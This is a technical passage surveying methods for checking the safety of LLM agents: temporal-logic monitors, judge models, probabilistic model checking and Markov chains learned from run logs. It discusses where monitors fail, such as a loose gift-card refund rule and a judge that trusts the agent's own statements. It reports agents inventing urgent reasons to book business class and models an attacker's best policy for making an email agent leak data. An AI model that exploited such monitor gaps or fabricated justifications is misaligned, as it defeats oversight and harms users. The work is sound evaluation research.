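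The benchmark has 12 workflow templates, covering patterns such as loops, branches and repeated processing of a list, at five levels of difficulty. The tools do simple integer arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so an agent can't guess the procedure from the names. The longest tasks need 50 tool calls. Seven models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the agent worked unaided. In "block-and-warn", the software stopped a rule-breaking call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. In "soft-block", repeated violations of the same rule ended the run.

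| Model | Score, unaided | Score, block-and-warn | Full-order rule satisfied, unaided | Correct answers, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 11.1% | 32.5% |
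| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 11.9% | 55.6% |

Block-and-warn raised the scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the two models that had done best unaided. Soft-block pushed three models below their unaided scores, since an agent can't recover once the software has ended its run. The last two columns also show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the agent followed the correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the right number while making its calls in the wrong order.

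It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 10% chance of a violation, but this is wrong. For a fixed set of rules with total weight $W$, the average shortfall is

$$1-\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\,P(\text{rule } j \text{ broken}),$$

a weighted average of separate probabilities. The probability of an unsafe run is the chance that at least one rule breaks. Suppose one agent breaks a rule worth a tenth of the total weight in every run, and another breaks every rule in a tenth of its runs. Both score 0.9 on average, yet the first always commits a violation and the second does so 10% of the time.

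The shortfall is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of any violation, and it can be far below that probability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shortfall is 26.5%, but it failed the full-order rule in 84.7% of checks. If each run has one such check, as the definition suggests, at least 84.7% of its runs contained a violation. A serious breach can also have little effect on the weighted score. In one task the weights add up to 46.5, so breaking a single rule of weight 3 lowers the score by only 6.5%.

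The weighted score is more useful as a training signal, because it gives partial credit for a partly correct run. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based half on this score, and its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. To estimate the probability of an unsafe run, an evaluator can use AgentLTL's separate verdict on each rule and count the runs that break at least one rule that matters for safety.

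### Checking plans, calls and collections of runs

Safety checks can cover more than a finished log. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates simulated household robots at three levels. At the semantic level, a model translates a safety requirement into a formula, and a program tests whether that formula is logically equivalent to a correct one. At the plan level, the program checks the agent's list of intended actions. At the trajectory level, it checks what happened in the simulator.

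Their cooking example shows why the levels can disagree, with a safe plan leading to an unsafe run. One rule requires the agent to turn the oven off after turning it on, and the plan is enough to check that. Another forbids paper towels near a hot oven. The plan doesn't include distances, so only the simulated run can show a violation.

At the trajectory level, Zhan and colleagues merge several runs into a tree that branches where the runs diverge. They then check rules written in computation tree logic, which can express that a property holds on every branch or on at least one. The branches cover only the collected runs, not everything the agent might do. The tree also doesn't record how often each branch occurs. The rule "no branch is unsafe" fails whether one run in a thousand is unsafe or 999 are, so an evaluator who wants a probability must keep the counts.

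Kamath and colleagues instead check each tool call while the model is still writing it. Their system, Agent-C, has a rule language with conditions such as `before` and `after`, and the rules can also query the tools' databases. A solver tests whether the proposed call would break a rule, given the run so far. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate another call. On τ-bench, conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks, probably because they received a permitted alternative rather than just a refusal.

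The 100% figure refers to the rules as written in Agent-C. The retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the corresponding Agent-C rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, a refund to a stranger's gift card would break the policy while conforming to the rule.

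MENTOR adds guidance toward finishing the task. It checks the order of calls with temporal formulas and their arguments with a separate solver. In the travel example, the agent may book business class only if it has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. When MENTOR blocks a call, it names a permitted next step or repairs the arguments. Its verdicts follow fixed rules, but a language model first turns free-text tool results into the facts those rules use. If that model makes an error, the verdict can be wrong even when the formula is correct.

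### How often the translation is wrong

Someone has to translate requirements like the gift-card rule from ordinary language into exact rules. Language models can do this cheaply, but Dantas and colleagues identify the quality of the translations as the main bottleneck in verifying agents. They cite a range of 24.8% to 34.2% correct translations from *Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024).

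Zuo and colleagues asked models to translate descriptions of planning puzzles into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and described a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but it matched the original description only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%. A planner would have accepted most of the incorrect translations and produced a plan for a different problem.

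These figures are for 2024 models and a planning language, so they are a poor guide to how well current models write safety formulas. Many of the errors also came from models adding object types that the given version of the puzzle didn't use.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on LTL itself in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 1,475 random formulas, described each in English in four ways, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 69.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 66.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. They can contain up to 80 symbols, many more than a typical safety rule needs, so models should translate simple rules more accurately. On short, regular formulas, the best method in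 *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) matched the reference text exactly in about 95% of cases.

But these two tests use placeholders such as "proposition 1", and a real rule has to use the right facts from the log. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) required models to use proposition names from a given context. GPT-4o, now an old model, was correct only 14.7% of the time even with five examples, mostly because it used names that didn't match the context or invented new ones. In the Sofia Li example, a model may therefore be most likely to go wrong when deciding what `verified` and `opened` mean, even though that step looks the easiest.

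A wrong formula can also look reasonable. For one requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models often wrote the if-then condition backwards. Reversed this way, the rule "if the agent sends a file, the file has approval" would become "if a file has approval, the agent sends it". That formula would flag an agent that holds back an approved file and pass an agent that sends an unapproved one.

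Bayat and colleagues reduce this risk by translating the formula back into English with fixed templates and asking the user to confirm it. MENTOR tests the formula on example runs. One model writes the rules, another writes and labels the runs, and a program reports every disagreement for the two models to resolve. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the formula captures every requirement. The two models could, for example, misread the manual in the same way. For a few important rules, an engineer can also write the formulas by hand and test them on runs with known verdicts.

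### How well models label whole runs

Some requirements, such as not misleading a customer, are hard to define in terms of tool calls. For these, evaluators usually give the log to a judge model. The judge has to consider the whole run because, as *AgentDoG* (2026) points out, the last message can look harmless even when an earlier action was unsafe.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, tested judges on 1,000 synthetic runs, of which 503 were safe and 497 unsafe. They built safe and unsafe versions from the same scenarios, and in some of the runs a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. People then reviewed every label. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, 76.7%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags). It doesn't directly show how many safe runs a judge flags by mistake, but the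 published figures are enough to calculate that:

| Judge | F1 | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 87.1% | about 40% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 75.0% | 73.8% | about 23% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 71.0% | about 18% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 88.9% | about 61% |

GPT-5.4 had the best F1 but wrongly flagged twice as many safe runs as Gemini-3-Flash. Judges built for one purpose may also fail at another. LlamaGuard3-8B, which was built to moderate conversations, flagged only 3.8% of the unsafe runs.

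A judge that can stop an agent also needs good timing. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed 16 models 1,139 runs one turn at a time and let them interrupt. Each run has an earliest turn with a sign of danger and a later turn at which harm becomes irreversible. An interruption is perfect if it falls between the two and the model identifies the right type of risk. The best model, GPT-4o, managed this in 40.74% of runs, and Gemini-3-Pro in 39.42%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it was also the test's main annotator, although a second model and human reviewers checked its labels.

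The models' most common mistake was interrupting too early. On average, they stopped 46.6% of the runs before the first annotated sign of danger and only 0.4% too late. All of these runs eventually become dangerous, so the benchmark can't directly measure false alarms on safe runs. But a run that hasn't yet shown any sign of danger looks much like a safe one, so the frequent early interruptions suggest that false alarms would be common.

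### What label errors do to a small probability

False alarms matter most when unsafe runs are rare. Let $p$ be the true probability of an unsafe run, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and $f$ its false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a safe run. The share of runs it flags is then

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

Suppose that 0.1% of runs are unsafe, and that the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. In 100,000 runs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe runs and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. The observed rate is 2.09%, about 21 times the true rate, and 96% of the flagged runs are safe. A judge that caught every unsafe run would do little better with the same false-positive rate, because it would still flag 1,998 safe runs.

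This effect is hard to see in ATBench because its runs are split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. GPT-5.4's precision there is 68.5%. If its error rates stayed the same but only 0.1% of runs were unsafe, about one flagged run in 450 would be unsafe. GPT-5.4's false-positive rate on ordinary office tasks is probably far below 40%, since Li and colleagues designed ATBench's safe runs to resemble unsafe ones, but an evaluator would have to measure it.

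If $s$ and $f$ are known, solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, $(0.02088 - 0.02)/(0.90-0.02)$ gives the correct value, 0.001. The correction works well when unsafe runs are common or false positives are very rare. It is useless when $s$ is close to $f$, because the judge then flags safe and unsafe runs about equally often. It can also give a negative probability if the judge flags slightly fewer runs than expected.

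For small probabilities, the main difficulty is estimating $f$ precisely enough. If the evaluator estimates the 2% from 1,000 safe runs, its standard error is 0.44 percentage points, more than four times the probability being measured. Reducing that error to 0.02 points would take about 490,000 safe runs with reliable labels. The evaluator also can't safely reuse an estimate of $f$ from another benchmark or agent. An agent that often discusses security in its messages may trigger more false alarms than an equally safe agent that says little.

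A better method is to have people review the flagged runs. If they confirm a share $r$ of them, then $p = qr/s$, which doesn't depend on $f$. In the example, reviewers would read 2,088 runs and confirm 90. If the evaluator knows only that the sensitivity is between 80% and 95%, the estimate still falls between 0.095% and 0.113%. The method requires careful reviewers and independent evidence of how many unsafe runs the judge misses, because those runs aren't among the flagged ones.

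The same equation applies to a monitor automaton. If its formula matches the policy and the log is complete, both kinds of error are close to zero. But if the formula wrongly forbids something that happens in 2% of safe runs, the monitor will flag those runs every time, so rerunning the monitor won't expose the mistake.

### What the log of one run cannot show

Some harms can't be detected from a single run. Suppose an agent handles requests for training courses and can read a confidential list of planned layoffs. It turns down requests from people on the list, citing the budget. It never sends the list to anyone, so each run satisfies `G !sent`, but an employee who compares refusals with colleagues could work out who is on the list. To detect the leak, an evaluator would run the same requests with different names on the list and compare how often the agent refuses.

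Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty because it applies to a set of runs. Elkoussy and Perez note that AgentLTL cannot express hyperproperties. Equal treatment is another hyperproperty. It may be reasonable for an agent to refuse one refund, but not to refuse customers with foreign names more often than others. A monitor can record each refusal, but the evaluator has to compare the refusal rates across groups.

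Whether a run is unsafe can also depend on the user's intent, which the log may not show. An employee who exports the customer list for an audit and one who exports it to sell may give the agent the same instruction, and the agent may make the same tool calls. From the log alone, an evaluator would have to give both runs the same verdict. Evaluators can sometimes rely instead on a fact the system records, such as a manager's approval, but that fact has to come from a reliable source. Anand and colleagues found that agents often tried to book business class after inventing an urgent reason, and a monitor that accepted the agent's own statement as evidence would have allowed those bookings.

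## Calculating the probability when every state is known

An evaluator can use the email agent's table of moves to calculate the exact probability of a leak in a few lines of algebra, without collecting and labeling any runs.

### The equations for reachability

Let $x_s$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ ever reaches an unsafe state. Katoen, in *Model Checking Meets Probability*, gives three rules for finding it:

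- If $s$ is unsafe, $x_s = 1$.
- If no path leads from $s$ to an unsafe state, $x_s = 0$.
- Otherwise, $x_s = \sum_t P(s,t)\,x_t$, where $P(s,t)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$.

The third rule averages over the next move because once the run has moved to $t$, its chance of ending up unsafe is the chance from $t$. The second rule is necessary because state E leads only to itself, so the third rule alone would give $x_E = x_E$, which is true of every number. With all such states set to 0, the equations for a finite chain have exactly one solution.

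For the email agent, $x_U = 1$ and $x_E = 0$, which leaves two equations:

$$x_D = 0.7\,x_D + 0.05, \qquad x_S = 0.7\,x_S + 0.2\,x_D.$$

The first equation gives $x_D = 0.05/0.3 = 1/6$. Substituting this into the second gives $x_S = (0.2/0.3)\times(1/6) = 1/9$. So `P=?[F U]` is 11.1%, about eleven times the limit of 1%. The two short runs that proved the violation account for only 1.7 percentage points of that.

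A horizon turns the equations into a recursion. Let $x_s^{(k)}$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps. It is always 1 for an unsafe state. For every other state it starts at $x_s^{(0)} = 0$, and then

$$x_s^{(k)} = \sum_t P(s,t)\,x_t^{(k-1)}.$$

| Steps allowed | Leak probability from D | Leak probability from S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 2.4% |
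| 4 | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 11.1% |

An evaluator who stopped every run after five steps would therefore see less than half of the risk.

Model checkers often use the same recursion to solve large models without a horizon, repeating it until the numbers barely change. This method, called value iteration, can stop before the values are accurate. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives an example in which the program stops once no value changes by more than 0.001, and the answer is still off by 0.0015. The values climb from zero, so if the target is an unsafe state, stopping early makes the agent look safer than it is. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the open-source model checker Storm, shows a larger error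 in a children's board game that the players win with probability 0.631 if they play perfectly. With the precision setting loosened from 0.000001 to 0.1, Storm returns 0.582.

### Unsafe actions and unsafe runs

The table of moves also gives the average length of a run. The email agent leaves S with probability 0.3 at each step, so it spends 3.33 steps there on average. Two thirds of runs go on to D and spend an average of another 3.33 steps there, so the average over all runs is 5.56 steps. PRISM can compute such averages with a separate operator, R, for expected times and costs.

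On average, 900 runs contain 5,000 actions, of which 100 are leaks. Scoring single actions gives an unsafe rate of 2%, while scoring whole runs gives 11.1%. Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of 5.56, the average number of actions in a run. The factor equals the average run length only because a run of this agent can contain at most one leak. If an agent could leak several times in a run, the factor would be smaller than the average run length.

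The chance of a leak at the next step is zero in S and 5% in D, so the 2% isn't the chance at any particular moment of a run either.

### When some choices stay open

Suppose an attacker can now write the emails that the agent reads while it is in D. The attacker has three kinds to choose from, with these invented probabilities:

| Email | Agent stays in D | Agent leaks | Agent ends safely | Leak probability from D if every email is of this kind |
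|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| Blunt order to forward the data | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Patient, plausible request | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 40% |

The leak probability now depends on the attacker's policy. Forejt and colleagues give the equations for the two ends of the range. For the maximum, each state where a choice is open takes the best option available:

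$$x_s = \max_a \sum_t P(s,a,t)\,x_t,$$

where $P(s,a,t)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$ under choice $a$. The minimum uses min in place of max. If some choices let a run circle forever, the equations for the maximum can have several solutions, and the smallest is the correct one.

In this example, `Pmax=?[F U]` is 26.7% and `Pmin=?[F U]` is 11.1% from the start state. The blunt order is the most likely to cause a leak immediately, but it usually ends the run, so the attacker does better by being patient. A more complicated mixture of emails can't raise the maximum, because a plain reachability probability always has an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice in each state.

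With a horizon, the attacker's best policy depends on the number of steps left. With one step left, the attacker should send the blunt order, which has a 20% chance of reaching an unsafe state, compared with 8% for the patient request. With two steps left, the attacker should send one patient request and then, if the run is still going, the blunt order, for a total chance of 24%.

`Pmax` assumes an attacker who always knows the current state. A real attacker usually can't see what the agent has in its context, so `Pmax` is an upper bound on what such an attacker can achieve. The gap between the two may be small. In a version of the board game where someone steals fruit before play begins, Volk and colleagues found that players won with probability 0.666 if they could see what was missing and 0.660 if they couldn't. But hidden information makes the calculation much harder, and no algorithm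 can solve every problem of this kind.

Errors in the probabilities can matter more than the open choices. When Volk and colleagues let each face of the game's die have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36, the best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. Suppose an engineer knows only that the original email agent has a 4% to 6% chance per step of a leak from D, with the chance of ending safely adjusted so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The probability of eventually reaching a leak could then be anywhere from 8.9% to 13.3%, however precisely the computer solves the equations.

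### A language model in a known environment

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied these methods to actual language models. They started from environments that already existed as MDPs in PRISM's modeling language, and let the language model make the open choices. Their tool works as follows:

1. It writes the current state into a prompt, along with the rules of the task and a request to answer with the name of an action only.
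2. It turns the model's reply into an action, and uses a default action if the reply is invalid.
3. It looks up where that action can lead and adds those states to the chain.
4. It repeats this for every new state until none are left, and passes the finished chain to Storm.

The chain leaves out any state that the model's choices never lead to. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), a study of policies for treating hospital patients, points out that this can make it possible to check one policy even when the full MDP is too large to check.

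Gross and colleagues used three small tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel. A player on a four-by-four frozen lake must reach a goal without falling into one of four holes, and slips sideways two times out of three. A trader must turn a small sum into 50 units of capital without going bankrupt. They tested five small open models, and compared them with policies trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The probabilities of reaching the unsafe state were:

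| Policy | Taxi: no fuel | Lake: falls in | Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because it never reaches the goal. Its chain contains only four squares, which on this map can happen only if it answers "up" on every square of the top row and slides back and forth along the edge forever. The trained policy's 18% chance of falling in is about as low as it can be for a player maximizing its chance of reaching the goal, since that chance is at most 82.2%. Exact safety figures, like benchmark scores, should be reported with a success figure.

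The taxi results are all 0 or 1 because every state in each language model's taxi chain has exactly one next state. A single run would have given the same answer. The calculation is more useful for the market, where Llama's chain has 691 states and 1,899 transitions.

These models are far weaker than current ones, so the table is mainly evidence that the method works. The method has two restrictions that matter for agents. The model must be memoryless, meaning that its input contains only the current state. It must also always give the same reply to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seeds.

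Fixing the seed can change the calculated probability a lot. Suppose that in some state a model chooses "wait" half the time and "send the file" half the time, and waiting leads back to the same state. A deployed agent that draws a fresh reply on each visit will eventually send the file with probability 1. With a fixed seed, it either sends the file on the first visit or waits forever, so averaging over many seeds would give only 0.5. The correct chain would include both replies with their probabilities, but the software that Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't provide those probabilities.

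### Policies that a language model writes

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) avoids the problem of varying replies by having a language model write the weights of a small neural network, which then chooses the actions in its place. The finished network never changes and takes almost no time to query, so Storm can check exactly what will run.

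DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for three environments with up to 14,551 states: a frozen lake, a taxi and a stock market. In all 18 attempts, the first network completed the task with the highest possible probability.

A harder requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never have fewer than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One of DeepSeek's networks met it with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. DeepSeek then edited the network using a list of its mistakes. The edited network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0, because its few remaining mistakes, unlike those of the old network, were in states that affected the result. DeepSeek repaired it after one round of feedback from Storm. This is more extreme than the gap between the email agent's 2% and 11.1%,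 because a better score per state came with a worse result for whole runs.

The result holds only for the modeled environment. Gross took six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Storm also verified only the networks, so a language model that wrote one could still behave unsafely as an agent.

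### Token prefixes as states

A chain can also describe the text of a single reply. Each state is a prefix, the tokens written so far, and each move adds one token with the probability the model assigns to it. Only one path leads to each prefix, so the chain is a tree. The tree is much too large to build in full because each step has tens of thousands of possible tokens.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, prune the tree of possible outputs. At each prefix, they keep the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or they have kept $k$ tokens. They assign the remaining probability to a single end state. They stop after $L$ tokens and check the result with Storm.

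The cut can remove the unsafe actions that a safety check is meant to find. Say an agent's next word is "send" with probability 50%, "draft" with 35%, "delete" with 5%, and something else with 10%. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the tree keeps only "send" and "draft", so the calculated probability of "delete" is zero. From the tree alone, we can conclude only that the true probability is between 0 and 15%, the total probability of the words that were cut.

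The probability lost to the cut also grows with the length of the reply. If every step keeps a share of at least $\alpha$, the tree is guaranteed to cover only $\alpha^L$ of the probability. In one test of whether text would lean toward male or female terms, models continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$. Mistral-7B's result was 3.65% for male and 0.30% for female. But $0.8^5$ is 0.33, so up to 67% of the probability may be missing, or more wherever the limit of 15 tokens applied first. The missing probability is enough to reverse the comparison. The 3.65% is exact for the cut tree but only a lower bound for the model itself, although Gross and colleagues call such results exact.

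*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of a violation by tracking the probability that remains unresolved. At each step, the program extends the most probable unfinished prefix. The lower bound counts only replies confirmed as violations, and the upper bound also counts everything unresolved. Both are valid whenever the program stops. On prompts meant to draw out toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens, the average chance of a toxic reply from Qwen3-4B was between 9.2% and 31.6%. Checking one prompt took about two minutes. The bounds are still wide, and the unexplored part grows with the length of the reply, which can reach thousands of tokens in a single agent step.

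### Which agent tasks are small enough

Solving the equations is rarely the obstacle. Forejt and colleagues reported that a model with 1.87 million states took 14 to 25 seconds, depending on the method, on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The time depends on more than the number of states, since a model with 166,000 states took more than three minutes.

Asking a language model what it would do in each state takes much longer. Llama needed about one second per state in the market task. At that speed, 1.87 million states would take three weeks. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state on the lake. Running queries in parallel would reduce the time. But if the agent's replies are random, the evaluator also has to query each state many times to estimate the probability of each reply, unless the probabilities can be read directly.

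An exact calculation is realistic for an agent that sees a short status form, picks from a fixed menu of actions and keeps no record of earlier steps. For example, a refund agent might see whether the customer is verified (2 values), the order status (5), the refund status (3) and the number of attempts left (4). That makes 120 states, few enough to query the model hundreds of times in each. The engineer also has to know how customers and tools respond to each action, which may be harder to find out than how the model behaves. Simple games, approval workflows and controllers for simulated devices can meet these conditions.

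If an agent reads free text and keeps its whole conversation, its states can't all be known in advance, because each new message creates a state that has never occurred before. Dantas and colleagues found no study in their survey that applied PRISM-style checking to the plans of language-model agents. They suggest learning a Markov chain from recorded runs and checking that instead.

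## Learning a small Markov chain from recorded runs

A learned Markov chain needs far fewer states than one that tracks an agent's full history. An engineer picks perhaps ten summary states, assigns every recorded step to one of them, and estimates the transition probabilities from how often each state follows another. The logs already contain the responses of customers and tools, so the engineer doesn't have to model those separately. The main weakness is the choice of summary states, because the chain keeps no other information about a run.

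### From logs to a chain

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a few yes-or-no conditions (predicates) that matter for the safety rule.
2. Check every predicate at every recorded step. The combination of answers is the summary state.
3. Count how often each summary state follows each other one.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities, usually after adding a small number to each count, which is known as smoothing.
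5. Ask a model checker for the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Wang and colleagues illustrate ProbGuard with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The three predicates, "stove on", "agent in the kitchen" and "time limit passed", give at most eight states, and the engineer removes any impossible combinations. In the learned chain, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the next step with probability 31/184, or 16.8%.

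*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) defines the agent's state as its latest activity instead of using predicates. This gave between 7 and 43 states for each of 12 public datasets. Features based on these states predicted task failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

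A state that records only the agent's latest activity works poorly for rules about order. For example, the state "look up order" doesn't show whether the agent verified the customer two steps earlier. Pairing each state with a monitor automaton would restore that information. Cho and colleagues also delete most transitions that occur only once in the logs to remove one-off digressions, but in a safety study such a digression may be the leak.

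Researchers found that a single automaton could replay the runs of four different language models on a customer-service benchmark, and they suggest that the tools and tasks shape behavior more than the model does. But replay tests only which moves occur, not how often they occur, so two agents with leak rates of 0.1% and 10% could share the same automaton.

### What a chain adds to a simple count

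Suppose an evaluator records $N$ complete runs from the same start state and uses the raw counts without smoothing. Let $n_s$ be the number of recorded moves out of state $s$, and $n_{st}$ the number that go from $s$ to $t$. A run that enters a state must also leave it, unless the state is an ending. For every state $t$ that is not an ending, therefore,

$$\frac{n_t}{N} = [t = \text{start}] + \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\cdot\frac{n_{st}}{n_s},$$

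where the bracket is 1 for the start state and 0 for the others. The expected number of visits to each state in the learned chain satisfies the same equations, so it equals the average number in the logs. The probability of reaching the unsafe state U is then

$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\cdot\frac{n_{sU}}{n_s} = \frac{n_U}{N},$$

which is simply the share of recorded runs that reached U. This holds even if the summary states are badly chosen. For the overall probability of an unsafe run, an unsmoothed chain adds nothing to counting unsafe runs.

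A chain is useful for other estimates, such as the risk for a run already under way, the risk within a different number of steps, or the effect of changing one probability. These estimates do depend on the summary states.

### Moves that never appear in the logs

Raw counts give every unseen move a probability of zero. If no recorded run contains a leak, the chain's leak probability is zero, however few runs there are. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a move from $s$ to $t$ as

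$$\hat P(s,t) = \frac{n_{st} + \alpha}{n_s + k_s\,\alpha},$$

where $k_s$ is the number of moves that are possible from $s$, and they set $\alpha = 1$. Impossible moves keep a probability of zero. For example, a car that has crashed can't go on to reach its destination.

Smoothing can have a large effect on a small probability. Suppose the logs contain 40 moves from state D, in which the email agent holds confidential data. The agent stays in D 28 times, ends safely 12 times, and never leaks. With $\alpha = 1$, the adjusted counts are 29, 13 and 1, so the estimated probability of an eventual leak from D is 1/14, or 7.1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.8%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of $\alpha$. The true value is 16.7%, and an agent with a 5% chance of a leak at each step has a 13% chance of getting through 40 steps without one.

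*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a similar tool that measures reliability. It adds 1 to the count for every destination, including the two end states, success and failure. It also calculates an uncertainty interval for each probability, which would at least show how uncertain an estimate from 40 moves is.

Seeing every possible move at least once can take many runs. If there are $r$ different moves and each appears in a run with probability at least $p_{\min}$, then Cho and colleagues show that

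$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

runs are enough to see them all with probability $1-\delta$. For 51 moves, each appearing in at least 1% of runs, that is 693 runs at $\delta = 0.05$. If the rarest move appears in one run in 10,000, it is about 69,000.

### How many runs ProbGuard's guarantee requires

ProbGuard's guarantee concerns the gap between $\hat p$, the probability calculated from the learned chain, and $p$, the probability in the true chain:

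$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Wang and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the estimate should be within ten percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. Even if the guarantee holds, it can't show that an agent meets the limit `P<=0.01[F unsafe]`, because an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true value of 10%.

The strong version covers a wide class of temporal properties at once. It requires the number of moves recorded from each state $s$ to satisfy

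$$n_s \ge (1.1\,B)^2\,\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}\left[\frac14 - \left(\max_t\left|\frac12-\frac{n_{st}}{n_s}\right| - \frac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right],$$

where $\delta'$ is $\delta$ divided by the number of states. The conditioning number $B$ limits how much an error in the single-step probabilities can grow over a whole run. Because the formula contains $B^2$, a chain with ten times the conditioning number needs about a hundred times as many observations.

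$B$ is large when an agent tends to stay in the same state for a long time. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying where it is, a 0.05% chance of becoming unsafe and a 0.05% chance of ending safely. Its chance of eventually becoming unsafe is 50%. If the per-step chances of becoming unsafe and ending safely were instead 0.07% and 0.03%, it would be 70%, so an error of 0.02 percentage points in each per-step chance changes the result by 20 percentage points.

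For the household agents, $B$ was between 1.0 and 481, and the strong guarantee required 530 to 100,000 runs. For self-driving cars, which stayed in the same summary state more than 99.9% of the time, $B$ was between 10 million and 100 million. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped the smoothing for the cars and used a weaker guarantee, which covered only the reachability property and required 185 to 1,016 runs.

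The lower figure, 185, is also what a standard bound requires to estimate any proportion to within ten points by simple counting. The two numbers match because an unsmoothed chain gives the same estimate as counting. The theorem behind the weaker guarantee covers the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the start of a run, but a monitor needs that probability from the current state, partway through.

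In the experiments, Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, which meets neither requirement. They acknowledge this and present the results as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

### What ProbGuard's experiments measured

In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot at temperature 0. At each step, ProbGuard calculated the probability that the run would stay safe and intervened if that probability was below a threshold $\theta$. In "stop" mode it ended the run, and in "reflect" mode it added a warning to the prompt that named the rule and the risky transition, then let the agent choose again.

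| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reflect | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

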